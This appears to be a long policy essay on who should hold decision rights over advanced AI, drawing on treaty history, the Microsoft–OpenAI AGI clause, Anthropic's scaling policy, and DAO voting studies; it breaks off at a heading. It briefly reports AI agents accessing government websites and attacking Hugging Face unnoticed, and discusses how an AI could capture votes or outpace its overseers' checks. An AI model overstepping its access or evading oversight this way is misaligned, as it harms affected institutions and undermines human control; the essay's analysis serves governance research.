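On 30 December 1946, the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Soviet scientists had started their first nuclear reactor five days before the vote, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

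The Baruch Plan never came into force, so it can't show whether countries would have complied with it. It is better evidence about how countries bargain once everyone knows who leads. The United States did offer to share control of atomic energy, which counts against the idea that a leader never would, though historians still argue about whether Baruch meant his terms to be acceptable. But the offer preserved the American advantage until the last stage, and the Soviet Union preferred to catch up.

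### The seabed: rules before any mines

Deep-sea mining is a much purer case of rules written in advance. Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese cover parts of the ocean floor. A consortium of companies lifted several hundred tonnes of them from the Pacific in a 1978 trial, but nobody was mining commercially when states adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982.

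Part XI of the convention made the minerals beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to manage them. A company that wanted to mine had to survey enough seabed for two mining sites and leave one to the authority, which could reserve it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The 1982 text also limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. It required mining companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy equivalent technology elsewhere.

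Countries whose companies could mine had the most to gain from escaping these terms. President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign, and several other industrial countries stayed out too. He objected partly to how the rules could be revised. A conference would review the system fifteen years after commercial production began, and if it couldn't reach consensus within five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments that would eventually bind all of them, including any that had not accepted the changes.

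Governments negotiated a new agreement without waiting for that conference, as the convention approached entry into force without most of the states that had the money and technology to mine. The UN General Assembly adopted the agreement on 28 July 1994. It set aside the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the amendment procedure to which Reagan had objected. It also required the Enterprise to start with joint ventures, and guaranteed a seat on the authority's council to the country with the largest economy when the convention took effect, the United States.

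Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but its Senate never approved the convention, so the country remained outside a regime that other countries had largely rewritten to suit it. It kept its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress had passed without an end date as an interim measure until a treaty took effect for the United States.

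On 24 April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences and permits under that law, including for areas beyond national waters. Within days, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, finalised a rule that lets companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit together. The US government regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas open to any country that hasn't agreed otherwise. The authority's secretary-general replied that no one can lawfully mine there except under the convention's regime.

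The authority had made itself easier to bypass by failing to finish its own rules for commercial mining. The 1994 agreement lets a state demand that the rules be finished within two years. Nauru, which sponsored one of The Metals Company's subsidiaries, made that demand in 2021. The provision worked as written, but it couldn't make the members agree, and the deadline passed in 2023 without finished rules.

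The regime has held fairly well among the states that joined it, during decades when mining wasn't profitable. Its first serious test came when a powerful country outside it saw commercial and strategic reasons to mine. As a penalty, the convention requires its parties to refuse to recognise rights to minerals that anyone takes outside its rules. That would matter to a company that needs to sell or refine the metal in those countries, but rather less to one that can do both in the United States.

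### Satellites: a deal with a date for replacing it

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, began under terms that its members expected to replace. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat's early history as part of its case for the model.

Communications satellites were new but already existed when countries negotiated the agreements governing them. The United States had launched its first in 1958 and had a large lead, and in 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. Negotiations began that August. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. The Americans had chosen a small group because it would be faster. In return for favourable terms, they committed to negotiating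 definitive ones later, which they expected to like less.

Each member's share of the votes depended on how much it used the system. Since nobody had used it yet, the members estimated future use from international telephone traffic. Some long-distance domestic calls also counted, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Guam. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members could dilute the founders' shares only up to a limit, and the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

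With a simple majority rule, the other members would have had no influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision therefore needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so the United States couldn't pass such a decision without some European support. If the members were deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for certain decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, and the votes of the three non-European allies were then just enough. Europe could therefore delay a launch and bargain over it, but couldn't block it indefinitely. The United States could block any decision. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

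The interim stage quickly produced a working network. COMSAT managed the system and bought the satellites from competing contractors. The first satellite launched in 1965, and in 1969 the network reached every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Members that invested received satellite service, a financial return and free access to the technical information.

In 1969 the United States convened the conference it had agreed to hold, and the parties finished the definitive agreements in May 1971. The agreements opened for signature that August and took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. They also created a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, although the United States had wanted to keep prohibiting them.

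The leading party thus gave up its majority on terms it had accepted nine years earlier. It had several reasons not to delay. The interim agreements required it to convene the talks, and they also set principles for the outcome, including protection for existing investments, so it knew roughly what it might lose. It also needed foreign governments to cooperate, because calls between two countries need ground stations in both, and those governments had to build the stations or let Americans do so. Forethought also argues that Washington wanted a Cold War propaganda victory in developing countries, which an openly American monopoly would have undermined.

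Domestic systems, regional systems and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001. Still, the interim deal did what its signatories intended and was replaced on roughly the terms they had foreseen. It took about two years to negotiate, far less than the ten to twenty that Glenn once expected for an AGI treaty. But the comparison makes AGI governance look easier than it is, because the Soviet Union wasn't a member. A deal among allies that excluded their main rival might not stop a race to build AGI, even though it was enough for a telephone network.

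### Microsoft, OpenAI and the meaning of AGI

A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI came closer than any treaty to setting in advance what would happen when AGI arrived. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research, with Microsoft as its preferred commercial partner. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology.

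OpenAI planned to keep AGI out of commercial hands. By November 2023, its website said that the board of its nonprofit parent would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. The page, as quoted by VentureBeat, also said Microsoft had accepted a request to leave AGI to the nonprofit "and the rest of humanity". Later that month the board, which had six members, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, and within days he was back and most of the board had gone. Since the board couldn't make the dismissal last, it would probably also have struggled to cut off Microsoft, the company's largest investor.

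The agreed definition was also vague, and it reportedly changed. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That wording doesn't specify which work counts or who measures it. Programmer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) cites a press report that a 2023 agreement added a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

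A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure what a system can do. A system could transform science while its owner lost money, and a company could earn $100 billion from software that nobody would call AGI. The profit figure also shifted the clause's protection to Microsoft, because the board could no longer shut Microsoft out before OpenAI had a system able to pay its early investors in full.

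Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when its arrival can be announced, which affects valuations and regulation. Here OpenAI controlled the definition, had the power to declare AGI, and would keep more of its technology and revenue if it declared early. Microsoft had the opposite interest. By June 2025 it was trying to get the clause removed by withholding its approval of OpenAI's restructuring plan, according to a report summarised by The Decoder. Microsoft could press for this without a breach of contract, because OpenAI wanted an approval that only Microsoft could grant.

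The new agreement of 28 October 2025 improved the procedure by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Under the terms set out in OpenAI (2025), however, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI, and was free to pursue AGI alone or with others. A verified declaration would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, and might end its access to confidential research methods before the scheduled date of 2030. The clause no longer served its original purpose of withholding AGI from a commercial partner, and the panel would mostly have been settling a dispute about money.

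Even that arrangement lasted only six months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Two months later the companies amended the contract again. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would continue through 2032 but would not be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* reports the figure, which neither company had confirmed. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and none of the announced terms still depends on it, though the full contract isn't public. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also describes it as gone.

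Both companies had reasons to welcome this. OpenAI could now sell through any cloud provider, and Microsoft, which held about 27% of the company after the restructuring, no longer had to worry about a declaration that AGI had been reached. Neither chief executive seemed attached to the concept. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft was sceptical of companies declaring for themselves that they had reached it, as The Decoder reported. "The rest of humanity" lost out, having had no part in the negotiation and no right to object.

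### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its commitment alone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and required stricter protections at each higher level. The company promised to pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could put the required protections in place, and to wait until the protections caught up.

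The policy had some practical effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level of protections to Claude Opus 4, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. It never announced that it had stopped training a model because the policy required it, so the most demanding part of the promise wasn't publicly tested.

The policy always allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances, and a later version added to them. The 2023 version allowed it only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. The October 2024 version added a more ordinary situation. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk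 publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company's main reason was that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused, because less careful developers would then set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It also said that some of the protections needed at higher levels were probably beyond any single company, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

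The argument has some merit, since slowing down alone had the same drawback in the bargaining example. But Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it already had strong rivals. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, so a version that lapses when competitors are close gives little protection during a race. Anthropic also gained commercially from the change, which is a reason for someone else to judge the argument. Under the policy, the company's own board approved amendments after consulting a trust that the company had set up to represent the public interest.

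### Who could refuse a change?

People often ask first for verification in an AGI agreement, and the atomic case shows why. Neither side would disarm or open its plants without a way to check on the other. In the later cases, the damage was done publicly. Trump published an executive order, Anthropic published its new policy, and Microsoft and OpenAI issued announcements. Inspectors could not have prevented any of these. Better verification raises *h* when the danger is secret cheating, but has little effect when a powerful party announces that it will no longer be bound by the rules.

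In that situation, the other parties need some way to make a party worse off if it leaves. Intelsat's smaller members had one, because a global network was worth much less without their territory and consent. The seabed authority's members can refuse to recognise mining claims, which may or may not be enough. Anthropic risked damage to its reputation if it abandoned its pledge, but nobody outside the company could penalise it directly.

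The Microsoft contract complicates this point, because the party with the most power to punish used that power against the rule. Microsoft could hold up a restructuring that OpenAI badly wanted, so OpenAI conceded on the clause. Leverage helps a rule last only if it belongs to people who benefit from the rule. Most of the people who benefit from limits on AGI are outside the companies, and many are outside the countries where those companies are based.

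The effect of planning for revision is harder to assess, because all four arrangements that took effect were later changed. Intelsat's members had agreed in advance when they would renegotiate and which principles would survive. The seabed convention also had a review procedure, but it was tied to commercial production that hadn't begun, and its power to bind dissenting states helped keep the United States out. Governments had to rewrite the rules another way. In the two AI cases, the parties restrained by the rule could change it whenever they liked, alone or by agreement with each other. Having a revision clause therefore seems less important than whether anyone who depends on the rule can refuse a revision.

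Intelsat is the one clear success among the five, and also the one where the leader had least to lose by keeping its word. When the American share of the vote fell to 40%, the United States was still the largest member of a network that was useful to it. A developer that submitted its most powerful system to an outside vote might permanently give up its lead, and no member of Intelsat ever had to keep a promise with that much at stake.

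## Who would hold the decision rights?

*AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Decides?* (Parekh, 2026) lists five candidates for who should decide about advanced AI. From narrowest to widest, they are one AI, a few laboratories, one national capital, two capitals acting together, and billions of people. Each might suit only some decisions, because "control of AGI" covers at least seven decision rights.

| Decision | How quickly it may have to be made | How far people can undo it |
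|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Weeks of planning | They can stop the run or delete the result |
| Use the model internally | Days, often before outsiders know it exists | They can withdraw access, but the work it has done remains |
| Release it to customers | Weeks | They can withdraw it, but not any harm it has done |
| Publish its weights | No urgency | Hardly at all, once others have copies |
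| Change its goals | Hours for new instructions, longer for retraining | Usually fully, while people still control the model |
| Halt it | Minutes or hours | They can restart it |
| Distribute the income | Months | They can change future payments |

These differences are a reason not to give every right to one body. Halting a system may have to happen within the hour, so that decision suits a small group that is on call and knows the machines. Dividing the income is more like setting taxes, so it can take months, and the people affected have a strong claim to be heard. Publishing the weights is the hardest decision to undo, so it should have the slowest procedure.

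Separating the decision rights makes sense even in a project run by one government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the United States might organise such a project, without taking a position on whether it should. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over new training runs and any expansion of what a system may do. Either technical staff or the leadership could trigger an emergency pause. One team would estimate the risks and another would manage them.

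But the rights affect one another, and dividing them carelessly can leave a gap. Suppose an international council must approve every training run above a certain size, but the developer can use its existing model internally without approval. The developer could set thousands of copies to work on getting the same capability from smaller runs, none of which would need approval. The council could still block large runs, but it would lose most of its control over whether the developer gets that capability. Any division of rights therefore has to cover internal use, which is the hardest part for outsiders to see.

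It is also easy to overlook who sets a model's goals. In July 2025, days after Elon Musk announced an improved version of Grok, his company xAI's model, it was praising Hitler in public. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the instructions around the model, so changing its behaviour had not required a new training run. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay by a former employee of a large DAO, uses the episode to argue that AI companies pay too little attention to who chooses a model's values. Anthropic publishes a long document describing the values it wants Claude to have, but the essay points out that the company could rewrite it at any time.

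### Who decides now

Today the developers hold nearly all of these rights, and at several of them one or two people can replace the board. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, largely through shares that carry ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes at its parent company through similar shares. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI.

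OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second body that chooses directors. Under OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, although it received only about 26% of the shares. Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the foundation's safety committee has the right to stop a model's release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. However, when the restructuring took effect, nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so most of them were overseeing themselves. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was an exception. The failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is another reason to be cautious about relying on a power to remove people whom staff and investors want to keep.

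Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also works through appointments. Anthropic designed it so that trustees with no financial stake in the company would come to choose a majority of its directors. The trustees don't approve training runs or releases, and they are only consulted on changes to the scaling policy. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, which widened the group of shareholders but gave no vote to people who own no shares.

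Governments have more rights to receive information about AI development than to make decisions about it. The EU AI Act goes furthest. A developer must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and must assess and reduce any serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which amounts to a right to reverse a release within Europe. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so much of it might not apply to a developer that kept a new system for its own research.

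California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in imminent danger. They must also give the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Neither law requires developers to get the state's approval for a training run or a release.

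No federal statute fills that gap. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported in August that officials had discussed the framework with the companies and had no plan to publish the details. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to release the framework because Congress was trying to write a law on the same subject. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that one bill, the FRONTIER Act, would now add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. It also notes that a group of business leaders wants the government to have authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically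 risky models.

The president may already have some emergency authority. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive control the supply of materials for national defence and compel companies to accept certain contracts. Read literally, the Act might allow the government to take over so much computing power that private frontier training became impossible. Lawyers disagree about whether that would work without Congress or the courts.

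A decision right is also of little use to someone who doesn't know when to exercise it. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator, the SEC. OpenAI had all the authority it needed to stop them, but Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts that the company didn't notice the intrusions and that Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them.

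### What the White House accord leaves to the companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess it. An independent committee of the company's board will receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

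The companies keep all seven decision rights: whether to train, use, release, publish, redirect or halt a model, and what to do with the money. They also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and doesn't specify a single method of testing. Görgen's main objection is that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. At Meta, the "independent committee" will consist of directors whom Zuckerberg has enough votes to remove.

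The audits may still do some good. An auditor who reports that a monitoring system doesn't work puts the problem on record, and directors who ignore it may later have to explain themselves to a court or to investors. But a company can replace an auditor it finds troublesome, and the commitments don't require it to publish the findings.

On 3 December the White House met the signatories and announced the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date.

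In October, Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) says the force has told AI companies to report incidents, but her earlier *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that it has no statutory authority. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. Those groups may influence the report, but being consulted gives them no decision rights.

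### Five groups that might share the decisions

In its June 2026 proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI says that choices about governing frontier AI should be made through democratic processes. Any such process has to specify who may take part, and supporters of decentralised governance disagree widely about who that should be.

Token holders have roughly the same claim as shareholders, because they put up money and lose it if the project fails. That justifies some say over how the project spends its funds, but it is a weak basis for authority over a system whose failures would mostly hurt people with no tokens. Token holders may also have poor incentives, since halting a training run would probably lower the price of their tokens. Buying a token requires no knowledge of AI. Token holders also decide slowly. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems* gives 27 days for an ordinary change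 and 37 for a constitutional one at Arbitrum, a blockchain network governed by token holders. A small council with emergency powers could act faster, but then the token holders would no longer be making the most urgent decisions.

Users can say that the system affects them directly and that it wouldn't earn much without them. They often know better than its designers how it behaves in a particular job or language. Few know anything about training runs, though, and with one vote among hundreds of millions, they would have little reason to learn. The developer could poll them through an app within a day, but it would also write the question, and many users might ask the model itself how to vote. People who don't use the system would have no say, even if they lost their jobs to it.

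The word "contributors" can mean the engineers who build a system, the people who supply its computing power, or everyone whose writing ended up in the training data. The last group includes a large part of humanity, and nobody has a convincing way to measure each person's contribution. The engineers understand the system best by far and can stop a run in minutes, but they depend on the developer for their salaries and often own shares in it. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned managers, months before agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests. Managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The employees knew about the problem but had no authority to halt anything, which is the best argument for Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency pause from below.

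Randomly chosen citizens have the fairest claim if everyone has an equal chance of selection, because neither money nor technical skill improves anyone's odds. They have fewer personal interests to protect, but they start with little competence. They can question experts for weeks, which gives whoever picks those experts a good deal of influence. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems* would give such a panel only foundational questions, such as what counts as harm and which limits no company may override. That seems sensible, partly because such panels usually take months.

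States can compel people to obey, which none of the other groups can do. OpenAI's blueprint says the US federal government also has abilities no company has, including access to classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear threats. An elected government can claim to act for its citizens, but many governments aren't elected, and even an elected one has no mandate from foreigners who would bear the same risks. A single state can move fast. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent intelligence, created in 1959, that in its first year cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Groups of states are much slower. National parliaments in the EU have eight weeks to object that a draft law exceeds the union's proper role, and the Commission can keep the draft even if a third of their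 votes go against it.

No group is good at everything, but that matters less if different groups hold different rights. A plausible division would let citizens' panels limit a system's goals and set the principles for sharing its income. States, advised by independent engineers, would approve large training runs. A few engineers or a single inspectorate could be enough to halt a run, while restarting it would require broad agreement. Token holders might decide how to spend the project's own funds, but there seems to be no good reason to give them any other rights.

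### One vote, three results

After agreeing who may vote, the parties still have to decide how to count the votes. Suppose a DAO has authority over a training run, and a member proposes halting it. One investor with 10,000 tokens votes against the proposal, and 400 other members with 16 tokens each vote for it. Under token-weighted voting, the halt fails by 10,000 to 6,400, although 400 of the 401 voters wanted it.

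One remedy is to give each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens, so that each extra token adds less influence than the last. The investor's 10,000 tokens now carry 100 votes. Each small holder's 16 tokens carry 4 votes, which gives the small holders 1,600 votes in total, and the halt passes.

But the voting software counts accounts, and one person can open many. If the investor puts one token in each of 10,000 accounts, every account has one vote, because the square root of 1 is 1. The halt then fails by 10,000 votes to 1,600. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

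The investor doesn't even need that many accounts. If *T* tokens are spread evenly over *k* accounts, together they carry

*k* × √(*T* ÷ *k*) = √(*k* × *T*) votes.

If the investor splits 10,000 tokens evenly across 256 accounts, they get 1,600 votes and tie, so 257 accounts are enough to win. The small holders could respond by putting each of their tokens in its own account, which would give them 6,400 votes. The investor could then do the same and win by 10,000 to 6,400, exactly as under token-weighted voting, because the square root makes no difference when every account holds one token.

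Square-root voting therefore needs someone to verify that each account belongs to a different person, as does giving every user one vote. Token-weighted voting doesn't, because splitting tokens between accounts gains no extra votes, which probably helps explain why organisations with anonymous members use it so often. The choice is awkward for anyone who wants both anonymity and protection from large investors.

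Verification creates another decision right, because whoever keeps the register of voters can turn people away or let fake voters in. A developer that registered its own users would therefore have considerable power over the electorate. AI systems that can imitate a person in conversation or on video make remote checks harder. Even an accurate register wouldn't stop the investor from paying 257 real people to hold tokens and vote as instructed. A secret ballot would make such bribes less reliable, because the buyer couldn't confirm how anyone voted, but votes on a blockchain are often public.

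### Can people govern something more capable than they are?

Even an honestly counted vote is a poor safeguard if none of the voters can judge the system. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government have always assumed that governors and governed have roughly comparable abilities. People can accept a ruler's reasons only if they can follow them, hold the ruler to account only if they can assess its performance, and contest its decisions only if they can tell when it has overstepped its authority.

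Rost tests this on an imaginary superintelligent AI with authority over one limited field, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. He applies six conditions:

- Its authority is legitimate.
- People can hold it to account.
- They can correct it or shut it down.
- It doesn't dominate them, meaning that it has no unchecked power to interfere in their lives.
- Its powers stay within their original limits.
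- The rest of the system survives if it fails.

He finds structural failures on legitimacy, domination, limits and resilience. He thinks better institutions might fix the problems with limits and resilience, but that legitimacy and domination would need new political theory.

His comparison with central banks shows why the gap in ability matters. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target, and eventually appoint someone else. Each check can work even when another is weak. If an AI is far more capable than its overseers, all the checks weaken together because they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI.

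People might be unable to follow the AI's reasoning only because the tools for examining it are poor, which better tools could solve. Or the reasoning might be beyond any human mind, even with full access to it. Rost accepts that his assessment would change substantially if poor tools turned out to be the reason.

He also considers the objection that his result is circular. His conditions come from democratic theory, which requires that people can understand and contest power, and he applies them to something he has defined as far beyond people. He replies that the same conditions give varied results for existing institutions, so they aren't rigged. This only partly answers the objection, since none of those institutions is by definition beyond human understanding. His better reply is that even if the failure is partly built in, the exercise reveals an assumption that political theorists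 had not needed to state.

Rost writes about an AI that governs people, whereas decentralised governance would put people in charge of the AI. An AI with no authority doesn't need to be a legitimate ruler, so some of his argument doesn't apply here, but the part about evaluation does. He says that checks can fail together wherever the gap between a system and its overseers grows faster than the tools for interpreting the system.

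A shared right to halt could work less well if the bodies holding it rely on the same evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five bodies each recognise a dangerous training run 80% of the time and wrongly object to a safe one 5% of the time, and that any two of them can halt a run. If their judgements are independent, they stop 99.3% of dangerous runs and only 2.3% of safe ones. Now suppose the five are still separate on an organisation chart, but all rely on the same test results from the developer or on the same AI adviser. If they are therefore always right or wrong together, they stop 80% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones, the same as a single body.

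While AI systems remain near the human level, the argument weakens the case for some candidates more than others. Engineers can still understand a good deal, states can hire engineers, and a citizens' panel can question them. Token holders and users have less reason to make the effort. These differences shrink as systems move far beyond human ability, because neither engineers nor citizens can follow the systems' reasoning. Company directors can't follow it either, so the argument doesn't justify the present arrangement.

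A state can send inspectors and compare several sources of information, while users mostly see what the developer shows them. A citizens' panel meets in person, so its members at least know that the others are human. In an online vote, a capable AI system, or someone using one, could run thousands of accounts, and it could buy tokens through intermediaries where votes depend on them. All of these groups, including panels and officials, would be vulnerable to persuasion.

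The seven decisions also differ in how much understanding they require. People can decide how to share income without knowing how the system earned it. They can say what goals it should have, though they may be unable to check whether it has adopted them. To approve a release, overseers must judge that the system is safe enough, but doubt is sufficient reason to refuse one. Overseers who can't understand a system could therefore still keep it switched off, provided the rules forbid running it without their approval. This would block some useful systems as well as some dangerous ones, and overseers would find it harder to keep refusing the more useful a system seemed.

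## How have decentralised bodies governed so far?

DAOs have voted on money and software for years, an alliance of decentralised AI projects merged its members' tokens in 2024, and a few AI companies have asked ordinary people what rules their models should follow. But no reported vote of token holders or citizens has decided whether to train, release or halt a frontier AI system.

### Who votes in a DAO?

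The most recent large study, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), covers 48 DAOs with some of the largest treasuries on Ethereum, using token holdings from 1 September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders together had more than half the voting power. Many of the DAOs run financial services, such as lending or currency exchange. The sample excludes DAOs that had stopped voting, so it probably makes DAOs as a whole look better than they are.

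One or two people can control a whole AI company. A DAO controlled by its ten largest token holders may therefore spread power more widely than any leading AI developer does, if those holders disagree with one another.

But control of a vote also depends on who takes part. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) covers votes at Uniswap, a currency exchange that runs on smart contracts, between September 2020 and April 2022. On average, the largest voter cast 46% of the votes. About 7 million votes, less than 1% of the billion tokens Uniswap has issued, were enough for that share because the holders of most tokens didn't vote.

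The study also tracked the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of all voters' shares. The index is 1 if one voter holds every vote and 0.1 if ten voters hold equal shares. A single voter with 46% adds 0.21, slightly more than the total for five equal voters. Uniswap's index fell gradually over the period, which means voting power became less concentrated, though it had started out very concentrated. An earlier study that Pahari and colleagues cite found that at Compound, a lending service, three voters on average were enough for a majority of the votes cast.

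Most DAOs in the 2026 sample also make holders register before they can vote. Registration is meant to exclude tokens that the organisation itself holds or that its staff haven't yet earned, but it also excludes many legitimate holders. In the 36 DAOs that require it, holders had registered only 21% of the eligible tokens on average. At that level, someone with just over a tenth of the eligible tokens could win every simple-majority vote, even if every registered holder took part.

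Many of the tokens not used to vote are held by exchanges and lending services, where their owners keep them to trade or earn interest. Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, but withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. Allowing exchanges to vote would raise turnout but give a few companies the votes of all their customers. Pahari and colleagues propose letting exchanges pass the votes on to customers in proportion to the tokens each one owns, as some stockbrokers do with shares.

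Only two of the 48 DAOs check people's identities. At one of them, Goldfinch, the registered share was 0.43%. This may partly reflect indifference, but it is discouraging for supporters of square-root voting or one vote per person, which both depend on identity checks.

Insiders also have advantages. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes an analysis of 872 DAOs in which a project's builders and administrators could, on average, decide votes alone in only 7.54% of cases, or about 66 organisations. The paper also reports that managers of proposals traded on what they knew and earned 9.5% more than the market, while other voters made no significant short-term gain. A vote on halting a training run would create a similar opportunity for anyone who knew the likely result.

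Delegation helps with turnout but often concentrates voting power further. In a fifth of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the ten largest delegates held over five percentage points more of the voting power than the ten largest direct voters. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 points. The one exception was the 0x Protocol, where members can divide a delegation among several people and delegation left power less concentrated. This is only one case, but it suggests that the usual rule of one delegate per wallet contributes to the concentration.

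Research on Uniswap, summarised in *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), found that delegates who held few tokens or had ties to major venture capital firms attracted a disproportionate share of votes. Still, a powerful delegate is less worrying than a powerful token owner, because members can take back their votes at any time.

Members of two DAOs in the 2026 sample, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, elect councils of seven for six-month terms. The software doesn't automatically transfer control of the shared wallet to the new council, so the outgoing council has to do it. If the outgoing council refused, the new one couldn't use the wallet.

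### How someone captures a vote

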